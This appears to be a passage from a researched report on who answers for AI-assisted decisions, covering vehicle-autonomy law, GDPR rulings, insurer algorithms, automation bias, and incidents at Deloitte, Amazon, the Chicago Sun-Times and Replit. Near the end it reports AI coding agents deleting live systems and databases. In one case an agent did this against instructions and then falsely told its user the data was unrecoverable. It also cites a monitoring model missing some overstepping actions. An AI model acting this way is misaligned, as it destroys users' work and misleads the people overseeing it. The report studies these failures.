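After a five-day hearing, an administrative law judge agreed that Tesla had broken state law and proposed suspending its licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV adopted the findings on 16 December 2025 but put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot". By 17 February 2026 Tesla had stopped using the word to market its cars in California and so avoided a suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).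 Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

The new name is more accurate but strange, because a car that needs supervision isn't fully self-driving. The word in brackets qualifies the rest of the name, much as the manual qualified the message of the commercial.

The DMV only had to show that the marketing was misleading, whereas crash victims, like the plaintiffs in Florida, have to connect their injuries to something the company did wrong. Buyers who sue over advertising may face a dispute about whether they saw it. Tesla has asked the Ninth Circuit to break up a class action by people who bought "self-driving" cars, arguing that nothing proves they all saw the statement they are suing over (Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*). A regulator can stop the use of a misleading name before anyone has to prove that it caused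 a crash, but changing the name in advertisements does not change the software in cars already on the road.

### Earlier research on what the names suggest

Researchers had tested some of these names well before the California ruling. In a survey published in June 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, asked about 2,000 drivers what they thought was safe to do while using systems called Autopilot, Super Cruise, Traffic Jam Assist, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPILOT Assist, without naming the carmakers. For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with no more than 33% for any other name. Super Cruise was the only one of the five designed for hands-free driving.

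This is the sort of evidence Cummings lacked, although it appeared after McGee's crash and covered drivers in general rather than Tesla owners. Tesla's own survey in Germany is only partly reassuring. Just 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself, but McGee didn't think so either. A question about whether a car is self-driving won't identify people who know it isn't but still expect it to save them.

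The word "pilot" may mislead people even in more modest names. In a 2018 survey by the American Automobile Association (AAA), 40% of Americans thought systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT and Pilot Assist could drive a car by themselves. None of these studies tested "copilot".

In a small experiment published in 2020, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety taught all participants about the same driver-assistance system. Some heard it called "AutonoDrive" and got an introduction that stressed what it could do, while the others heard it called "DriveAssist" and got one that stressed its limits. The AutonoDrive group was more likely to overestimate the system and to feel comfortable doing other things while using it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the name from that of the introduction, but the combination is realistic because buyers usually get a name and a sales pitch together.

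Experience with a car does not necessarily correct the impression. When the Insurance Institute surveyed about 600 regular users in 2022, 53% of those with Super Cruise were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise has a less suggestive name than Autopilot, but it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, which may matter more than the name. The three groups had also bought different cars and may have differed in other ways. All this research is several years old, and the systems have become much more capable since, which could make people trust them more whatever their names.

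The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, investigated Autopilot and concluded that the name suggests drivers aren't in control, and that other carmakers mostly use milder words such as "assist". A better name would not have fixed the design problem the agency also found, which was that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to keep them attentive.

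### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has tried to settle in advance the question that the Florida jury had to answer six years after the crash. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 became law on 20 May 2024 and covers England, Wales and Scotland. Under the Act, a car drives itself only if equipment controls it, no person is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, and it can drive safely and legally without that monitoring. A Level 2 system doesn't qualify because it needs a person to monitor it in this way.

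The government can authorize cars that pass this test. Each authorized car must have a company, called an authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for how the car behaves when it drives itself. The company can face fines and other sanctions, and it commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds information they need.

The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, this person generally can't be guilty of offences that arise from the way it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. They remain responsible for other things, such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts. Some vehicles will have no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator will oversee their journeys.

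The handover from the car to the person is the difficult moment. Air France Flight 447 showed how badly a sudden handover can go, and McGee's car switched Autopilot off less than two seconds before the impact. The Act requires enough warning for the person to prepare, and the car must still handle the situation safely if the person doesn't respond. But once the warning period ends, the person is legally the driver again. How fair this is will depend on how much time regulators allow.

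A separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. A bystander in Angulo's position would not have to prove that the software was defective, which would be a large improvement, but only authorized cars are covered. McGee would still have been the driver if he had crashed in Britain with the same Level 2 system.

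The Act also lets ministers reserve certain words for authorized vehicles, and it will be an offence for a business to market a vehicle in a way likely to make people wrongly believe that it can drive itself safely without monitoring. If ministers reserve "self-driving", Tesla could not use the word for a car that needs supervision, even with "(Supervised)" after it. "Autopilot" and "copilot" are harder cases because neither literally means that nobody needs to watch.

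Most of this was not yet in force at the end of 2025. The government aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, and consulted in 2025 on which marketing terms to reserve. It planned to allow small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026, under separate permits. On that timetable, a British driver who uses an assistance system in December 2026 is still responsible for everything the car does.

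## Whether a human reviewer really decides

A British driver who must watch the road is responsible for the car, however badly they watch it. In other areas of law, responsibility can depend on how much the person in charge actually did. Copilot framing depends on the claim that a person decides, and several courts have begun to test it.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, it must provide safeguards, which usually include the right to have a human step in. Because of the word "solely", a company can argue that Article 22 no longer applies once an employee has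 approved the machine's result, though two rulings in 2023 made that argument harder to sustain.

### A credit score as the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions, much as Workday says of the employers that use its hiring software.

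In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice rejected this division of roles and held that the credit score was itself an automated decision because lenders drew strongly on it. A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases".

The judges were worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have no way to get the explanation she had a right to. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

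A 2023 Verfassungsblog commentary notes that the outcome rests on the German court's factual finding. A bank whose loan officers regularly lend to people with poor scores would be in a different position. The test is practical because a court can count how often people depart from the machine's result, but the count can mislead. Loan officers who study every file and agree with a very accurate score 98% of the time look the same by this measure as officers who never open a file.

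### Uber's risk team

Eight months earlier, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had considered a case in which the reviewers were the company's own staff. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software flagged the suspicious behaviour, and Uber said two members of a risk team then weighed other facts before confirming each case.

The court found that Uber had not shown these reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", overturning a lower court on this point. Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer, describes the ruling as a rejection of Uber's reliance on "humans in the loop". Uber lost largely for lack of evidence. It did not explain how its staff had influenced the decisions, and the court had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted after a warning and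 then judged based on a conversation (WageIndicator's *April 2023*).

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which the court thought made real human involvement plausible enough. This is a fairly low standard, since the interviewer may already have decided, but an interview at least lets the driver give Uber information the software didn't have.

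Uber also had to explain its automated decisions to the other three drivers. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber had not done so and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when no human really decides. The EU AI Act also covers systems that advise a human, provided they count as high-risk, as many systems for hiring, credit scoring and medical devices do. Under Article 14 of the Act, vendors must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate in the circumstances, the overseers must be able to:

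- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Article 26 places the matching duties on deployers, who must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and keep any of its logs under their control for at least six months.

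Together, the two articles divide responsibility more sensibly than Microsoft's consumer terms do. A vendor must build a product that people can check, rather than just telling users to check everything, and a deployer must appoint reviewers who have the power to say no. However, neither article sets a minimum time for a review or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. A company could train its staff about automation bias, record the training, and still have staff who approve nearly everything.

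A July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

### Cigna's medical directors

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so patients who suspect that software denied their insurance claims have relied mainly on their insurers' promises.

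The health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The software compares the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis code and flags claims that don't meet Cigna's coverage policies. A Cigna medical director, who is a doctor, then signs off on the denial. Patients who sued in 2023 allege that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

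Cigna's plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors operated its claims algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that Cigna could not satisfy the plans by letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button." He also thought that a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could not even provide oversight.

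Drozd had to assume that the allegations were true, but Cigna disputes them. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and that the process was meant to speed up approvals.

Some of these reviews may need very little time. If a policy covers a test for only five diagnoses and the claim lists a sixth, a doctor has little to think about. But then the doctor also adds little, and a patient who paid for a plan that promised a doctor's judgment got something closer to an automatic check of a code against a list. The patient's records might have shown a good reason for the test that the code would not show.

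The case has also shrunk. Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six patients lost their other legal claims because Cigna produced unrebutted evidence that PxDx hadn't reviewed their insurance claims. Only two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed that the plaintiffs file their request to represent a wider class on 29 October 2026, and the court had earlier scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

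### UnitedHealth's "guide"

Families allege that UnitedHealth used estimates from a tool called nH Predict to cut off coverage. The tool estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division involved, told Becker's that the tool is "used as a guide" and doesn't make coverage determinations (Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

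Whether a tool is only a guide depends on what happens to employees who ignore it. The health news site STAT reported that managers had set a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. To meet that goal, staff could depart from a 20-day projection by only about five hours. If the report is right, UnitedHealth could truthfully say that people made the decisions, but those people would have had control in name only.

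The families' main surviving claim is breach of contract, because UnitedHealth's coverage documents said clinical staff and physicians would decide. On 9 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on whether it had designed nH Predict to replace physicians' judgment. UnitedHealth must also disclose how its internal AI review board oversaw the tool, and how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the care coordinators who made recommendations. UnitedHealth objected that some requests rested on the "faulty premise" that the tool makes coverage decisions. The court deferred that question and did not require the company to hand over the source code.

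The order mentions a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using the tool. This suggests the tool contributed to the increase, but other policies may have changed at the same time.

The "90% error rate" attributed to an AI in social media posts is less reliable. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, responds to posts that presented it as breaking news. In the complaint, 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the families say only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the figure can't be the error rate for all denials.

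The families have until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). In August UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. The families, who want compensation for overpaid premiums, argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the request came more than a year too late.

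### Why careful people miss a machine's mistakes

A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim has hardly tried to review it, but people who do try also miss a great deal. During the Second World War, British radar operators missed more signals the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in laboratory experiments published in 1948. He asked people to watch a clock hand for an occasional double jump, and their performance fell within half an hour.

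*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why it is hard to supervise a machine. Engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The person gets less practice but has to take over when the task is hardest, as the pilots of Air France Flight 447 did in 2009. If a computer weighs more information than a person can, and faster, the person can't follow each step and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants, but a manager who receives a fluent 40-page report from a copilot is in a similar position.

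Automation bias may also lead people to overlook something because the machine didn't flag it, or to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, in which students monitored a simulated cockpit with or without an automated aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although their other instruments showed it was wrong.

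Professional experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Even the most experienced did much worse when the suggestion was wrong.

Studies of language models have found similar results. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants a business problem that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. In a 2025 randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan advice from ChatGPT on six cases. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

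| Experiment | Participants | Correct in the comparison condition | Correct when the machine was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | Students | 97% (no aid) | 59% (aid missed the event) |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Least experienced radiologists | 79.7% (correct suggestion) | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Most experienced radiologists | 82.3% (correct suggestion) | 45.5% |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Consultants | About 84% (no AI) | About 60–70% |
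| Qazi and colleagues | Physicians | 84.9% (correct advice) | 73.3% (half the cases had errors) |

The rows can't be used to rank the professions because the comparisons differ. The physicians' drop looks smallest partly because it averages over cases with and without errors, and it was probably larger on the cases with errors alone.

Reviewing is hard even for people who know they are looking for errors, like the managers in the document-review experiment. Relying on AI may also weaken the skills that reviewing requires. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used an AI assistant scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those who worked by hand, and the gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. Reviewers of AI-written code have to find bugs,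 so this result is close to Bainbridge's point about practice.

### Better systems, less attentive reviewers

Many of these experiments used planted mistakes or models that are now old. Current models make fewer mistakes, but this gives reviewers less reason to stay alert. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022), a field experiment with 181 recruiters, found that those who received recommendations from a high-quality AI put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those with a weaker AI.

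Even so, inattentive reviewers don't necessarily make the overall result worse. In an invented example, an old system is wrong in 10% of cases and its reviewers catch half of the mistakes, so 5% of cases still end in a mistake. A new system is wrong in 2% of cases and its bored reviewers catch only a tenth of the mistakes, so 1.8% of cases do. Customers are much better off with the new system. But its reviewers contribute almost nothing, and an employer that blames one of them for a missed mistake is using that person as a moral crumple zone.

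### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that most assume people can oversee algorithms in ways the evidence suggests they can't. He argues that these policies can do more harm than good, because a reviewer's presence makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and the vendor shift responsibility to the reviewer when something goes wrong.

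Poland's job centres are an example of what worries him. Between 2014 and 2019 they used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Officially, a clerk decided every case, but clerks changed the software's result in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Researchers at the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, pointed to a lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the software was objective.

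Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency adopted it.

This demand is sensible for decisions about benefits or prison, where a government can take time to run tests. It fits office copilots less well, since few companies will run an experiment before letting staff use one to summarize emails. Green's evidence also comes mostly from older systems that produce scores or recommendations, and his claim about false reassurance is harder to test than his claim about human error. Removing reviewers can also deprive people of a chance to answer an accusation, which the one Uber driver who got an interview at least had.

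### What helps reviewers

Defenders of human oversight can reply that most reviewers have had poor working conditions and would perform better if those conditions improved. Some evidence supports this.

People seem to judge an AI's answers better when it expresses uncertainty. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with or without an AI search engine. When the AI expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately, though they still accepted some wrong answers. This works only if the system is less confident when it is wrong, and language models can state falsehoods with complete confidence.

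Slowing people down also helps. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people wait for the AI's suggestion or commit to their own answer first. People relied less on wrong suggestions than they did when the suggestions just came with explanations, but they liked the most effective designs least. Microsoft's designers proposed "intentional friction" for Copilot for similar reasons. A vendor that adds enough friction to make a difference risks losing customers to a product that is easier to use.

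The evidence on training is weaker. Qazi's physicians had completed at least 20 hours of AI training and still followed bad advice. Among Dell'Acqua's consultants, those given an introduction to using GPT-4 did worse on the misleading problem than those given only the tool. Practice with actual failures looks more promising. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let engineering students experience an automated aid's mistakes during training, and the students later checked its advice more thoroughly, though some still followed a wrong diagnosis.

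### How often people approve what an agent wants to do

AI agents ask for permission far too often for most people to think about each request. A programmer who uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may have to approve dozens of commands and file changes in an afternoon. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Claude Code auto mode* that users approve 93% of these requests.

Anthropic's 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because attentive users would produce the same rate if 93 of every 100 requests were harmless. Judging their attention would require the share of harmful requests they approve, which can't be calculated from the overall approval rate.

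Many users eventually stop reviewing each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the figure rose above 40% among users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching for trouble. That can be a better use of their attention, though it depends on noticing trouble in time, which Mackworth's clock-watchers found difficult. The data covers only one company's coding product in early 2026, so it may not describe people who use agents to buy supplies or send emails.

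Anthropic responded to the constant approval requests by having a second AI model screen the agent's actions and block the risky ones. In its tests, the screening model missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Without the same figure for human approvers, we can't tell whether the model catches more of these actions than a tired programmer would.

### What real control requires

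Suppose an insurer's software proposes denials, and the insurer asks a doctor to review 40 of them an hour, or one every 90 seconds. If the screen shows only a procedure code, a diagnosis code and the software's recommendation, extra time won't help much, because the fact that would change the decision is in the patient's records. The doctor needs those records and enough time to read them, at least for cases where they could matter.

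A competent reviewer can reach an answer without the software. A cardiologist may have no basis for questioning a denial of speech therapy, and a doctor who has spent three years only approving recommendations may be out of practice even in cardiology. The insurer could have its doctors decide some cases before they see the recommendation. This would maintain their skills and show how often they disagree with the software when it hasn't influenced them.

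The doctor also needs the authority to overrule the software without a supervisor's permission, and overruling it has to be practical. If accepting the software's recommendation takes one click but rejecting it takes a written justification, a phone call and a worse performance review, doctors will usually accept it. The doctor should also be able to refer a doubtful case, for example to a specialist with time to examine it, without falling behind on the other 39. Company rules on sign-off can provide for this, but a performance target like the one STAT reported at UnitedHealth would undo it.

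An insurer can check whether all this works by planting errors, much as airport security projects images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. The insurer could slip 20 clearly wrong denials into a month's work and count how many its doctors stop. If they stopped 17, it would have the sort of evidence of human review that Uber lacked in Amsterdam, whereas stopping only three would show that the software was making the decisions.

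## How organizations assign sign-off and blame

If an insurer wrongly denies a patient care, the denial carries the name of the doctor who reviewed it, even if that doctor was reviewing 40 denials an hour. Someone at the insurer set that pace, and someone also bought the software, designed the screen and decided how to treat doctors who disagree with the software.

Many employers have a simple rule that whoever uses AI at work owns the output. British police forces give Copilot users similar guidance. The rule is easy to remember and gives people a reason to check the output. But it covers only the last person to handle the work, and most errors also have earlier causes. An investigator tracing the full history would ask who chose the tool, who set the deadline, who drafted the text, who approved it, and whose name came up afterwards. Organizations rarely publish enough to answer all five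 questions. A report by Deloitte Australia is a partial exception, because the government has released much of the correspondence about it.

### One report's path through Deloitte

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm to examine the computer system that automates welfare penalties. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

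Deloitte proposed using generative AI to analyse the system's code, and its client, DEWR, agreed to a tool based on ChatGPT that ran in the department's own cloud account. Near the end of the job, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house AI platform, to shorten the summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. Deloitte described all this in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. HRD's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company* notes that DEWR's approval did not cover the later tasks.

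DEWR, the client, helped set the deadline. On Tuesday 1 July 2025, a DEWR official proposed sending comments on Wednesday, leaving Deloitte Thursday for edits and formatting, and receiving the final report on Friday. In emails that DEWR has published, the official also listed 12 formatting problems, nine of them about broken links in footnotes. So someone checked the footnotes before publication, but only to see whether the links worked.

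The published correspondence hides the names of Deloitte's staff, so the public can't tell who typed the prompts or who approved the results. Deloitte said that its team had been trained in AI, including the need to check output against sources, and that a review had corrected some errors and missed others. The missed errors included two nonexistent books attributed to a real legal scholar, Lisa Burton Crawford, and a quotation from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. Chris Rudge, a welfare law academic, spotted the fake works because he knew his colleagues' real ones, according to Accounting Times' *Partner responsible for Deloitte AI bungle reportedly leaving the firm* (2025).

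Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed DEWR of the cause of the errors. In a letter that DEWR has released, its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, replied that "at no point" had the firm told her department that AI was to blame. She also asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract, and the firm repaid it.

The firm's explanation also changed. In September it said its review had missed some errors. In an October letter (Deloitte, 2025), its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologized to DEWR because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both could be true if the team did some checking but less than the firm required. The October explanation suits Deloitte better because it suggests that the firm's normal process would have worked, while the September one leaves open whether that process could catch a plausible,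 well-formatted reference to a nonexistent book.

The partner responsible for the report was reportedly retiring from the firm by December 2025. The blame went to someone with real authority over the work, unlike in Elish's moral crumple zones.

Deloitte and DEWR both say the errors did not affect the recommendations, but fixing them took longer than a correction to footnotes normally would. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed what the firm called a comprehensive review, and DEWR published the corrected report in October. The department then had to replace that version on 3 February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

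The government has tightened its contracts too. Under new templates from the Department of Finance, an agency either refuses the use of AI or consents to particular systems. If it consents, the supplier must check the output and keep detailed records of how it used the systems. A connection to the Deloitte case is likely but unconfirmed, since the notice about the templates doesn't mention the firm. Oberon Review reports that the government also plans a clause making consultants "fully responsible" for their work whether or not they use AI. That rule is sensible between a client and a firm because the client can't see who did what inside the firm, but it leaves the firm to decide which of its people should answer for an error.

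### "User error" at Amazon

Amazon sells an AI coding agent called Kiro, and its own engineers use it, so the company is both vendor and deployer. In December 2025, engineers let Kiro make changes to a system in Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The agent deleted and recreated the system, causing a 13-hour outage in part of AWS, according to a Financial Times investigation described in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

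Amazon disputed this account and attributed the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the problem affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted the company about it. It added that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change.

That last point is partly right, since an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the same system by hand. But "user error" suggests a slip by the person at the keyboard, whereas organizations usually set and audit permissions. The Decoder reports that the AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator and that AWS did not require a second person to approve their changes. Managers had also set a goal of 80% weekly use of AI coding tools and were tracking adoption, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS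 outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, so the engineer who used Kiro was doing what the company wanted.

Amazon responded by introducing mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This fits the wider explanation better than it fits "user error", because retraining would have been enough if one careless user had been the whole problem.

A second dispute began in March 2026, when four serious incidents hit Amazon's shopping site in a week, one of them lasting six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer run of incidents, but that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the outages. According to Amazon, none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI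 tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Amazon nevertheless says the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description. Its reasoning seems to be that bad advice is inevitable and that its systems should have stopped one mistake from spreading. That is a reasonable way to run a website, but by the same reasoning the engineer wasn't the main cause either. Somebody had also left the wrong instructions in the wiki.

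The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools (Fortune, 2026). According to NDTV, Business Insider described a 90-day "code safety reset" under which engineers need two reviews before changing any of 335 critical systems. The reset is compatible with Amazon's denial because it applies to everyone who changes those systems, with or without AI. It is unclear whether the senior-approval rule ever existed.

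Such a rule would take up senior engineers' time. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly in which nearly 30% of senior developers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of juniors. AI coding tools have improved a great deal since then, but a senior engineer who has to approve everyone's changes still has less time for each one. The senior engineer also becomes the next person to blame, even though no approver at that level can supply missing safeguards alone. According to Roytburg, Dave Treadwell, the executive who ran the March meeting, had acknowledged in a note to staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established.

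### The summer reading list

On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a summer supplement that recommended books by well-known authors, and more than half of the books didn't exist. The first was "Tidewater Dreams", supposedly by Isabel Allende. The Philadelphia Inquirer carried the same supplement.

Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer, used AI for research and did not check the results, which he called "a really stupid error on my part", according to Fortune (2025). The syndicator he worked for, King Features, is owned by the media company Hearst and supplies ready-made sections to newspapers. It fired him and said it had a strict policy against using AI to create content, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list*.

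Buscaglia was plainly careless, and unlike a doctor with 90 seconds to decide, he had time to check. Looking up a novel would have taken him less time than describing it. But the list passed through two companies after it left him. Nobody at the Sun-Times's owner, Chicago Public Media, read the section before it was printed, and the company had not reviewed such inserts before, according to 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*. Two months earlier, the paper had announced that 20% of its staff were taking buyouts, KPBS notes. The buyouts made a new check harder to staff, but they don't explain the lack of review, since the paper already skipped it.

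King Features' ban on AI did little except make it easier to fire the writer. A ban works only if somebody looks for violations, and an editor using a search engine would have found this one. Melissa Bell, who runs Chicago Public Media, accepted some of the blame. She said it was "equally unacceptable" that the paper had not told readers the section came from outside its newsroom, and she promised not to charge subscribers for that edition, according to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List*. The paper also said it would label licensed material and apply its own standards to it.

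### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, whose product lets people make software by describing it. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it not to make any more changes without permission. It also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't get the data back.

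Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly took the blame. He wrote on X that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and offered Lemkin a refund. Replit began separating customers' test databases from their live ones, and promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

Nolan describes a similar accident with the opposite result. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when it erased the live site and a database with years of course material. A setup mistake on his new laptop had led the software to treat the live system as safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS, and wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" and removed safety checks by letting the agent make the changes itself.

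Several differences may explain why the vendor apologized in one case and the user did in the other. Lemkin had forbidden the changes, whereas Grigorev had chosen to let the agent make them. Replit also sells to people who can't read code, so it could hardly tell a customer to review the commands more carefully. And Lemkin complained to a large audience, which gave Replit a commercial reason to respond well. Replit's response shows that a vendor can accept responsibility for an agent's mistake and stay in business, but not what a court would have decided.

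### What failed and who paid

| Case | What failed | Who took the blame | Who paid | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Reviewers missed invented sources | The firm and, reportedly, a partner | Deloitte repaid about 22% of the contract | Corrected reports; stricter contract templates for AI |
| Amazon, December 2025 | An agent had wide permissions and needed no second approval | The "user" | Amazon, and customers who couldn't use the service | Mandatory peer review for production access |
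| Amazon, March 2026 (the AI-related incident) | An engineer followed bad advice, and the mistake spread | An engineering team | Amazon, in any lost sales | New internal guidance; reportedly two reviews for critical systems |
| Sun-Times | Neither the writer nor the newspaper checked the list | Mainly the writer | The writer lost the job; the paper gave up one edition's subscription revenue | Labels and standards for licensed sections |
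| Replit | An agent could delete live data against instructions | The vendor | Replit, through a refund; Lemkin, in lost time | Separate test and live databases |

Who took the blame varies a lot from case to case, but the fixes are fairly similar. Nearly all of them add a check or barrier that managers could have added earlier. The main problem with telling users that they own the output is that it can end the inquiry before anyone asks why nothing was in place to keep one person's mistake from reaching the public. This can happen even when the statement is fair to the user, as it was to Buscaglia. Courts have partly avoided this problem by disciplining the supervising lawyer as well as the one who wrote the brief.

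These are also famous cases. Companies probably handle most AI errors in private, for example by quietly firing a junior analyst, which leaves no letters for a government to release.

### Singapore's framework for AI agents

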